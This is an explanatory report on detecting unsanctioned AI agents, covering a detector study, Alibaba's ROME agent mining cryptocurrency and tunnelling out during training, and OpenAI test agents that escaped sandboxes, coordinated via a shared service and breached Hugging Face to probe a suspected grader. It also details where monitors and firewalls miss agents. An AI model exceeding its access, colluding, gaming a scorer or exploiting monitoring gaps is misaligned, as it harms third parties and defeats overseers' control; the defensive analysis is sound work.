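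A key on the list can also be a warning sign if it appears in the wrong project. The handbook for researchers recommends a separate key for each project, mainly so that users can track activity and costs. If a deployer follows this advice and finds the customer-service key in an accounting script, the script is worth investigating.

A match shows only that a program could call a model. The key may have expired, or nobody may ever have run the program. Confirming a call requires the provider's usage records or a log of the program's connections. Finding an old key is still useful even if no program has used it, because the deployer can revoke it before an agent finds it. In the earlier example of a shop's agent that took a key from an old settings file, a search the week before could have prevented the call.

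The search fails when an agent uses its deployer's key. Suppose a company gives its coding agent a key to a model through an environment variable, as is good security practice. The agent then writes a script that sends 50,000 customer records to that model without approval. The script contains the variable's name but not the key, and the company's approved scripts contain the same name. All these scripts connect to the same address and charge the same account. The unapproved script's prompt might also be ordinary, such as a request to summarise each record.

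A subagent may leave even less evidence in files. If the approved software can start subagents by itself, the agent needs no new program or key, and the model writes the subagent's instructions during the run. The unsanctioned call differs from the sanctioned one in its purpose or volume. A file search can't measure volume, although the provider's usage records might show it.

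## A test of detectors for unapproved agents on company laptops

A home-made agent may have nothing distinctive in its file, but when it runs it must contact a model and carry out commands. In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested whether that activity is enough to detect it. They compared four detectors on one Windows laptop: one that matches program names, two that use only behaviour, and their own Agent Detector, which also checks what service a program contacts. Agent Detector did best, although several features of the test favoured it.

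The test was about finding agents that a company has not approved. None of the agents in it rented a server, started a subagent or copied itself, so the results apply most directly to unsanctioned model calls.

### Unapproved AI tools in companies

Surveys suggest that employees at many large companies use unapproved AI. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third of the 6,000 employees at large organisations surveyed by the computer maker Lenovo used AI outside the IT department's control. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, reviewed industry surveys and found that unapproved AI applications often stay in use for long periods.

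According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches and linked unapproved AI to 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. This doesn't show how common the problem is in organisations without breaches. Such surveys also tend to count chatbots together with agents.

Agents could make the problem grow faster than chatbots did, because an agent can write new tools, and some of those may be agents too. Canale and Soulis describe this with a simple model:

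*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ

Here *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and *δ* is the share that the company retires each month. A fraction *φ* of the tools are agents, each of which creates *σ* new tools a month. *A*ₜ is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates *ρ* tools a month. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, agents create tools faster than the company retires them, and the total grows exponentially.

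In the paper's illustration, which uses invented numbers, *σφ* is 10% a month and *δ* is 5%, so the stock of tools would double in about 14 months even if employees stopped adding to it. Raising *δ* to 15% would stop the exponential growth, but the stock would still settle at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so the model doesn't show that any company is near the threshold. Detection matters in the model because a company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

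### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces an agent can leave on a laptop into six layers. They compared Claude Code, Anthropic's packaged coding agent, with a short Python script that imitates an agent:

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, location, publisher | Recognisable install path | Only the name of Python |
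| Runtime structure | Processes a program starts, code it loads | Started two command-line programs | Started one command-line program |
| Network | Connections and the services behind them | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions, packages | Editor extension, package, launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings, lists of tool servers | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
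| History | Traces of past use | Recent activity in its project folder | Nothing |

The runtime and network layers show current activity, and the other four show what someone installed or used. A signature check on a packaged agent can use those four layers, so it may work even when the agent isn't running. The home-made script produces useful evidence only while it runs.

### The bench and the four detectors

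The bench is a set of short trials. Each trial starts one or more programs, waits eight seconds, then observes them for 24 seconds. Canale and Soulis ran every trial five times with an ordinary user's rights and counted a detection if it occurred in most runs. They also ran the whole bench five times with administrator rights.

The 12 agents were synthetic and involved no working model. A typical one kept a connection open to a real model service and sent it a request with an invalid key every five seconds, which the service refused without charge. The agent also kept a shell (a program that runs typed commands) open and sent it a harmless command each time. The agents differed in programming language, how they reached a model, and whether they used extra tools such as a web browser. One used an imitation model running on the same laptop.

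Three further trials used AI components that are not agents by themselves: a program that loads a library for running models, a tool server, and a script that contacts a model but has no tools. Canale and Soulis left these trials out of the recall and precision figures.

Five of the nine benign workloads were ordinary developer jobs, such as installing a package or building a program. Three were copies of the synthetic agents, but these copies contacted a service unrelated to AI. The last was a script that inherited a setting with the address of a model service but never contacted one.

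The signature detector looked for the program names of known agents. The first behavioural rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that had a connection on the port used for encrypted web traffic and had started a shell. The second rule applied the same test to every program. Agent Detector combined evidence from all six layers.

| Detector | Agents found | Benign workloads flagged | Recall | Precision |
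|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% | Undefined |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 75% | 69% |
| Behavioural rule for all programs | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 83% | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% | 100% |

The interpreter rule has a recall of 9/12 = 75%. It raised 13 alarms, 9 of them real, so its precision is 9/13 = 69%. The rule that covers all programs has a recall of 10/12 = 83% and a precision of 10/14 = 71%. The signature detector raised no alarms, so its precision is undefined.

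Both behavioural rules missed two agents. One used a local model and was missed because it had no outside connection. The other controlled a browser and was missed because it never started a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent that ran under an unfamiliar program name. The false alarms were the three copies of agents and a standard command for installing a package.

The precision figures depend heavily on which benign workloads the researchers chose. Without the three copies, the only false alarm would be the package installation, and precision would rise to 90% for the interpreter rule (9 of 10 alarms) and 91% for the other rule (10 of 11).

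The mix of programs in a real office would lower precision, because most of them aren't agents. Suppose one program in 100 is an agent and a rule flags one in six of the rest, as both rules did with the workloads that weren't copies. With 83% recall, only about 5% of its alarms would be real. One in six is a rough guess from six workloads, but false alarms also occurred on the laptop itself. There, the rule for all programs correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a popular code editor and the Windows desktop program.

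Agent Detector's score is also less certain than it looks. It found 10 of the 12 agents in all five runs and the other two in three runs each, for 56 of 60 possible detections. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 in most runs. The false-alarm test used only nine benign programs, and a detector that wrongly flagged a third of all benign programs would still have about a 2.6% chance of flagging none of the nine.

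### Programs that behave alike

Canale and Soulis explain the behavioural rules' false alarms with an argument about "behavioural twins". They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

The identity *ι*(*p*) contains any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher or a web address. The behaviour *β*(*p*) contains everything else: the kinds of process it starts, the files it changes, and the number, timing and size of its connections. The names of general-purpose programs such as Python count as behaviour, because they don't identify a product.

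Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only *β* receives the same input for both, so *f*(*a*) must equal *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

In one test pair, an agent and a matched program ran the same Python script with the same shell. The agent contacted Anthropic, and the other program contacted an index of Python packages. Both behavioural rules flagged both programs.

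The argument is almost trivially true of exact twins, so its practical importance depends on how many harmless programs come close to being one. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents may differ from ordinary automation in ways their simple rules did not cover. For instance, a model's reply arrives in a characteristic stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after the reply ends. A better detector might use these behavioural features.

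Research on encrypted traffic suggests that such features carry a lot of information. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the timing and volume of traffic between users and 50 agents, without reading the content. It identified which agent was in use with a score of 0.866 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,838 runs of multi-agent systems and found that one agent's traffic could reveal the kind of task.

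Both groups sorted AI traffic by agent, model or task, but a company would first have to separate it from all its other traffic. The bench couldn't have tested this approach, because its agents received error messages instead of model replies. Traffic analysis would also need equipment on the network path and wouldn't show which program or user was responsible.

Behavioural rules can also misclassify an agent as an intruder. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes a week of customer data from June 2026. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the official Python installer by a method that intruders often use. When Sophos's software blocked the attempt, Codex tried another method common among intruders, and the software blocked that too.

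Sophos argues that some rules should keep firing on agents, because actions such as reading stored passwords are risky whoever does them. A behavioural rule can therefore be useful for detecting actions that no agent should take, even if it is a poor way to find agents. Sophos doesn't report how many agents triggered no rule, so its data give no estimate of recall.

Even a detector that uses both *β* and *ι* can't determine whether the deployer approved an action. If an approved agent starts the same cloud job once at its user's request and once unprompted, the *β* and *ι* features can be the same both times.

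### Adding the identity of the service

Agent Detector's main rule flags a program that is in contact with a model and has started a shell or an interpreter. A program that only contacts a model could be a simple chat program, and developer tools normally start shells, but a program that does both comes close to the definition of an agent. The twins started shells but contacted no model service, so Agent Detector didn't flag them.

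To apply this rule, Agent Detector has to identify the service at the other end of a connection. Windows lists the numerical address of each connection but not the service's name. Agent Detector finds the name by checking Windows's temporary record of recently looked-up names and by comparing the address with ranges that a provider reserves for its own service.

Anthropic publishes such a range, so a connection to it was enough for Agent Detector to flag an agent. Four of the synthetic agents used providers behind shared delivery networks, where one address can serve many unrelated websites. Agent Detector treated those connections as weak evidence and flagged the four agents only because they had also started a shell.

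This method still depends on signatures. The detector's catalogue has 184 entries for model services and related infrastructure, plus signatures for 39 tools. Someone has to keep both lists up to date, which Canale and Soulis compare to maintaining an antivirus product's signatures. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. One entry also caused the detector to report leftovers of a tool that wasn't installed, because a different product had started using the same settings folder.

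A list of services is probably easier to maintain than a list of agents, because one entry covers every employee-written script that contacts the same provider. But in a separate trial, Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't on the list. Both behavioural rules flagged that agent, though they would also have flagged a harmless program that behaved the same way.

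The perfect recall also depends on counting contact with a model as detection. For two of the 12 agents, the one that controlled a browser and one that connected only intermittently, Agent Detector established that a program was in contact with a model but not that it was acting on the replies. It reported the same thing about the script with no tools, which isn't an agent. If detection required evidence that the program was acting on the replies, recall would be 10/12, or 83%, the same as for the better behavioural rule, still with no false alarms. Evidence of contact is enough for a deployer who wants to know about unsanctioned model calls.

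### What an hourly scan misses

Agent Detector scanned three times within about half a minute of an agent's start in the bench test, but in normal use it would scan once an hour. The test therefore measured performance close to the best case, and Canale and Soulis ran further experiments to see how quickly performance falls.

The first experiment used an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between contacts. The agent was scanned 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes, and it had an open connection during 18 of the scans. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38%. Only 4 scans found an open connection and a shell at the same time, and detecting an agent behind a shared network would have required both.

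How much this matters depends on how long the agent works. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of success, eight scans during a working day would find such an agent at least once about 98% of the time. An agent that worked for one hour would usually go undetected. A script that runs for five seconds has only about a 1 in 720 chance of running during a scan. The bench included a five-second agent, and no detector found it because the scan came after it had finished.

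An agent that stays connected can be hard to identify too. Windows deletes its record of a looked-up name after a while, and an agent that keeps one connection open doesn't need to look it up again. Canale and Soulis ran four such agents for six minutes, one for each provider behind a shared network, and repeated this three times. All stayed connected throughout, but Agent Detector linked the connection to its provider in only 168 of 288 scans (58%), and in none after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, the link lasted less than a minute. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that had been connected to one of these providers for an hour.

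Continuous monitoring could close much of this gap. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule to detect programs that look up a model service and then start a shell, but they did not test it. The rule would use logs that Windows can already collect. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a monitor that runs in the core of the operating system and continuously tracks agents' processes and files. It made the test workloads take 0.2% to 3.5% longer. In one controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events across several processes that was missing from the application's own trace.

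Observing more often doesn't help a detector find activity outside its view. None of the four detectors found an agent running inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave no processes on the laptop, so Canale and Soulis excluded them from the test.

### Rules changed after the first results

Canale and Soulis changed Agent Detector twice after seeing its bench results. The first version wrongly flagged the script that had inherited a model service's address. The next version missed all four agents whose providers were behind shared networks. The researchers first blamed the limited rights of an ordinary user, but the detector also missed these agents when run as an administrator. The cause was an error in how the detector looked up names, which they corrected before the final runs.

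The researchers disclose these changes and say the five trials involved no longer count as an independent test. In the remaining trials, the final version still found 8 of 8 agents and flagged none of 8 benign workloads, but this sample is even smaller. The same people wrote the agents, the twins and the detector, so the bench may be missing harmless programs they didn't think of.

### Packaged products

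The signature detector scored zero because it searched for product names, and every synthetic agent in the bench was a script without one. The result does not measure how well such a search finds commercial agents.

On the researchers' own laptop, the signature detector recognised the real AI tools that were running. Agent Detector, which also checks installation records and settings, correctly reported five installed tools, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the Codex application, as well as leftovers from three others. Canale and Soulis checked its findings with a separate script that read similar records, so both methods could have missed the same tool.

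A preview feature of Microsoft's Defender security software finds agents by recognising products on a published list, which includes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Microsoft says the feature supports more than 20 agents, with more being added. It may find most of the agents a company needs to know about if staff mostly install well-known products, but it would find far fewer if they write their own. Canale and Soulis have not measured how common home-made agents are, and they propose a trial of a few weeks on employees' laptops to find out.

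## Alibaba's ROME agent and the firewall alerts that exposed it

Unlike the agents in Canale and Soulis's test, none of which acquired computing power, Alibaba's ROME agent used it without permission. During training, it mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) meant for that training. It also opened a connection that gave an outside machine a way into Alibaba's cloud. Nobody had told it to do either. A network firewall raised the first alarm, and the researchers then traced the traffic to the agent through its logs.

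*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident in about a page. It is a long technical paper on ROME, an open model for coding agents, and the software built to train it. The passage gained wide attention only in March 2026, after Alexander Long, founder of the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

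### Training in a sandbox

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME earned a reward for a coding task only if its work passed all the tests. During each attempt, the agent's actions run in a sandbox managed by Alibaba's ROCK, which can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. ROCK can also restrict each sandbox's network access, but the researchers don't say whether those restrictions were active during the incident.

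Mining means performing repetitive calculations in return for coins. It takes so much computing that most miners join a pool, which divides the work and the rewards among its members (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CryptoCatch*). A miner in a pool has to keep contacting the pool's servers, and a firewall may detect those connections.

### From the first alert to the agent

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. The alerts included attempts to reach Alibaba's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers note that their first warning came from the firewall rather than from their training curves.

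The ROME team initially treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as badly configured rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. This was a reasonable guess, because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company SonicWall's count of over 300 million incidents of unauthorised mining in 2023.

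But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the alert times with its system and training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent had used tools and run code. The model's logs for those episodes showed the agent requesting the actions that led to the traffic.

| Record | What it showed | What remained unknown |
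|---|---|---|
| Firewall alerts | Training servers were sending suspicious traffic | Who or what was causing it |
| Alert times compared with training records | The traffic coincided with particular episodes | Whether the agent had caused it |
| Model logs | The agent had requested the actions that led to the traffic | Why it had done so |

Matching the times of firewall alerts to agents' requests would have been weak evidence without the content of the logs. If 1,000 agents each requested one action a minute, about 17 requests would begin every second, so any alert would coincide with several harmless requests by chance. Matching times narrows the search, but someone still has to read what the agents requested.

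A firewall alert can't replace those logs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *IPS*, the documentation for its firewall's intrusion-prevention system, an alert lists the addresses and ports at each end of a connection and the data that triggered it. These details can identify a server, but one server may run many sandboxes, so the alert may not identify the sandbox involved.

Monitoring the server itself can narrow down the cause further. Park and colleagues built a detector that monitors the requests programs make to the operating system. It first finds suspicious machines, then the process responsible. In tests with 123 real samples of mining malware, it scored 96% on the first step and 92% on the second, using a measure that combines precision and recall. At Alibaba, however, identifying the mining process would not have shown whether an intruder, an employee or the agent had started it. The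 agent's log of tool calls could show that.

ROCK's design probably made the logs easier to use. It collects logs centrally, and every request from an agent to its model can pass through a single service, together with the full history of the episode. The same investigation would be much harder for a deployer whose logs are scattered across agents, especially in an incident involving many agents, such as the one at Hugging Face.

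### What the firewall recognised

The researchers do not name the firewall product or the rule that raised the alerts. The product was probably Alibaba Cloud's Cloud Firewall. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for defending against mining programs*, this firewall recognises the addresses of mining pools, the common formats of messages between miners and pools, and downloads of known mining programs. It also uses models of normal traffic to find uncatalogued programs.

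The mining alerts therefore probably came from matching signatures against live traffic instead of code. The alerts about the internal network may have come from a policy rule, which flags any attempt to reach a forbidden machine, whether or not it matches a known attack.

A signature can match network traffic even when the agent's own file contains nothing to match, because the mining pool's address may already be on a list of known pools. The same signature would match if an intruder had installed the miner, so the first alerts didn't point to the agent.

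The mining traffic was also unusually easy to detect by signature. A server for training language models has no legitimate reason to contact a mining pool, so a match is strong evidence that something is wrong. Most unsanctioned computing is less conspicuous. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run extra subagents inside Alibaba's network, it would not have contacted a pool and might not have triggered an alert.

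It isn't clear whether the firewall detected the connection to the outside machine. The researchers describe it as a reverse SSH tunnel, which starts from inside a network and then lets someone outside send commands back through it, so rules that block incoming connections may not stop it. Alibaba Cloud lists an alert category for connections to addresses that have received similar remote-control connections before, but this wouldn't cover an address with no such history. The researchers mention the tunnel separately from the alerts, so they may have found it in the logs.

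Lists of mining pools also have gaps, because pools change their addresses and some are private, as Shi and colleagues explain in *CryptoCatch*. They add that most pools now offer encryption, which hides the messages a firewall would otherwise recognise. Alibaba Cloud's documentation from January 2026 says that its intrusion-prevention system could not decrypt such traffic, although some rules could recognise encrypted connections by other characteristics. However, the company's undated overview of the same system lists decryption of outgoing traffic as a feature.

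Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a classifier on the timing and size of encrypted traffic. It achieved precision and recall of 99%, but about half of the test traffic came from mining. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if only one traffic sample in 10,000 came from mining, about 1% of the alarms would be real. The researchers therefore added a second step that contacts each suspicious address to check whether a mining pool answers. In a test of 149 known pool addresses, 147 answered.

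A file scan might also have found the mining program. Park and colleagues note that attackers typically build mining malware from an existing tool, so a signature for that tool could also match the malware. Alibaba's researchers don't say which program the agent used or whether it wrote its own.

Resource accounting might have missed the mining because Alibaba had already assigned the GPUs to training. The researchers say that mining raised operating costs, but a spending alert might have shown nothing unusual, and the only sign might have been slower training.

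### What nobody outside Alibaba can check

The researchers don't report how much computing power the agent diverted, how long the mining lasted or how many runs it affected. They also don't say whether the firewall blocked the traffic or only reported it, as Cloud Firewall can in its monitoring mode. They publish none of the alerts or logs, so outsiders can't check how well the alerts matched the logs.

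Time to detection is also unknown, both for the first alert and for the team's realisation that the agent was responsible. The first alert may have come quickly, since Alibaba Cloud advertises real-time alerts, but the researchers don't say when the mining began. Tracing the traffic to the agent took long enough for the violations to recur across several runs. Until then, the team could have responded to the alerts as an outside intrusion and left the agent running.

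The firewall exposed at least one real incident, but nobody knows how many it missed, so we can't estimate its recall from this case either. The team later combined the logs from its entire dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour it found into categories. Comparing those findings with the alerts could have shown what share the firewall caught, but the researchers give no counts.

The agent may not have been ROME. Press accounts use that name, but the passage refers only to "the agent" and appears in a section about preparing training data. The team used several other models to generate such data, including a larger Alibaba model and Anthropic's Claude. However, the researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning and matched the alerts with records of that training, which suggests the agent was ROME or an early version of it.

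No independent source has confirmed the incident. Alibaba and the paper's lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately respond to questions from The Block. The OECD lists the case in its incident monitor as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, but an AI wrote the summary, and the reasons given for including the case mostly describe other events.

### Claims about the agent's motive

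The researchers write that the behaviour emerged as "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous, because an instrumental action is a step towards a goal, whereas a side effect is a by-product. The researchers say the tasks required neither the mining nor the tunnel, but they don't explain what goal either could have served, and they quote none of the agent's reasoning.

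Several news outlets suggested explanations for the agent's behaviour. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that AIs with very different aims would all benefit from gaining power and staying active. That could be right, but supporting it would require evidence of what the agent meant to do with the coins or the tunnel.

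Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects the idea that the agent made a conscious decision and describes mining as a way to earn a higher reward. But the reward for coding tasks came from passing tests, and the researchers present no evidence that mining helped the agent pass them. Training can also reinforce a useless action that happens to occur in successful attempts, so the agent may not have had any plan for the money.

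Someone could also have planted an instruction in material the agent read (prompt injection). According to heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*, the researchers ruled this out. In their account of the incident, they say only that the task prompts did not request mining or tunnelling. Many of the team's training tasks came from public code repositories, and a file in one could contain such an instruction even if the prompt did not. The researchers report no sign of this, but they don't describe checking for it.

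### Changes to the training data

The team responded by creating data for later training. It collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built a system that inserted hazards, such as a malicious file in a code repository or a misleading tool description, into otherwise ordinary tasks. It then produced examples of agents completing these tasks safely. The team doesn't report whether unauthorised mining became rarer afterwards.

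Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Live Science also report that the team placed tighter restrictions on the model, but the researchers' own account of the incident mentions no such restrictions. It also leaves unclear whether their first suspicion was partly right. The agent may have requested the connections, and badly configured rules for outgoing traffic may have let them through.

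Alibaba Cloud advises customers to block all outgoing traffic from their servers except to trusted addresses. For a coding agent, the list of trusted addresses would need to include the sites from which it downloads software. If the list left out mining pools and unknown machines, the firewall could block direct connections to them without anyone needing to know the agent's motive.

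## OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident: which signals appeared and when

OpenAI got its first warning in late May 2026, when an internal team saw some of its agents' unapproved activity. This was more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On June 27, responders investigated an alert about the activity, and on-call staff let the agents continue. OpenAI shut down the agents' test only after another alert on July 19, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

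### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

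However, the sandboxes shared an internal service called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and later found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

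According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the flaws, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject such answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI didn't use such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

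### Unapproved collaborators and computing

OpenAI's evaluators had started all of these agents, so counting the running agents would not have revealed a problem. No agent had started another, so none was another's subagent. But the effect was similar, because an agent that was supposed to work alone got help from hundreds of others, including the model use that OpenAI had allocated to their tasks.

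The agents divided up the work much as a company might. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

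The agents also used computers that OpenAI had not given them. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, then used it as a route to the internet and a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Earlier, in an unrelated run on May 26, agents started a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service, using access tokens that other people had left exposed. On July 19, agents started jobs in OpenAI's own cloud.

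A file scan would have found little at first, because the agents didn't need to exploit any flaw to create the original message board. They used a service they were allowed to use and credentials that OpenAI had issued to them, so their activity differed from normal use only in its purpose.

A simple signature worked after the event. The agents began messages on the main July board with the same two letters, which Wijk and colleagues used to pick out about 1.2 million entries from roughly 20 million. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of files. But nobody could have listed that two-letter prefix beforehand. A search designed for the earlier board would probably have missed the July one, because the agents had switched to a different way of storing messages.

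Comparing Artifactory's accounts with a list of approved ones might have worked better. On June 26 agents created administrator accounts on the service and began installing plug-ins. Responders found these on July 5, after Artifactory had failed. A daily comparison could presumably have exposed the accounts within a day instead of nine, and it wouldn't have required knowledge of how AI agents behave.

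### Dates and delays

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's timeline, which uses Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message on Artifactory | None recorded |
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say what the team did |
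| June 27 | A security tool flags a scan of OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory fail | Responders find unauthorised accounts and plug-ins and rebuild the service; cyber tests resume on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards | None recorded |
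| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks the agents out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI begins to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compare records and link the incidents |

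The alert on July 19 came 68 days after the first message, 11 days after the agents regained internet access on July 8, and 8 days after they first broke into Hugging Face.

The activity went unnoticed for less than the full 68 days. An internal team saw some of it after about two weeks. By June 27, 46 days after the first message, responders knew about the message board, and on-call staff could recommend stopping the run. If detection means that someone able to act recognises the problem, it took at most 46 days, and the other 22 were a delay in responding.

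After the successful alert, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool.

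### Why the early warnings didn't stop the agents

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to explain, because responders had already found the message board. The test asked agents to attack software, so a network scan may have looked like part of the job. That wouldn't explain why staff accepted the messages between agents that were supposed to work alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misread the evidence, lacked the authority to stop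 the test or thought they would lose too much by stopping it.

The response to the July outage was more forceful but dealt mainly with the damaged service. Responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Other responders had known about it for eight days. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

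All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its staff. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a change to the company's alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weak.

The delay also affected how the models behaved. OpenAI was still training the research model while agents were using the first message board, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the old messages but could not undo that training. On July 8, agents running the research model found a new way to leave messages, and other agents soon joined them. Missing a warning during training can therefore cause problems even after engineers repair the flaw the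 agents used.

OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had been using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The distinction matters for escalation because a security team can patch a flaw and close the case, but if a model was looking for flaws, the team has to worry that it will find another.

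### Service load, network scans and identity requests

The outage was a crude signal that exposed the agents only because they used Artifactory so heavily that it failed. A group that used it less could have continued without causing an outage. OpenAI reports no second outage between July 8 and July 19, although the agents wrote over a million entries to the main message board in that time. Load may still be worth monitoring, since a rule that flagged unusual growth in load could have fired before the service failed.

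The network scan on June 27 was a more specific signal. Scanning is a common step in an intrusion, so a rule can flag it without a list of known agents. But it is also normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test. The alert was correct and led responders to the right test, but it didn't show whether the scan was within the agents' task.

The identity-related requests on July 19 were harder to dismiss. The alert concerned unusual calls associated with the roles Artifactory used in OpenAI's cloud. Artifactory distributes software packages and presumably makes few such calls, so a change would stand out. At Alibaba, mining traffic from a training server stood out for a similar reason.

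OpenAI's discovery of its role was also partly luck. OpenAI says that the agents' actions against its own infrastructure, which triggered the July 19 alert, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

The two companies then connected the cases by matching known strings. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. These matches worked like signatures, but only after each company had found its own evidence and compared it with the other's. Neither company says when Hugging Face first found the server's name, so it isn't clear whether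 they could have made the link sooner.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from the usual noise. It then looks for connections between the serious ones. The company says this correlation revealed the intrusion.

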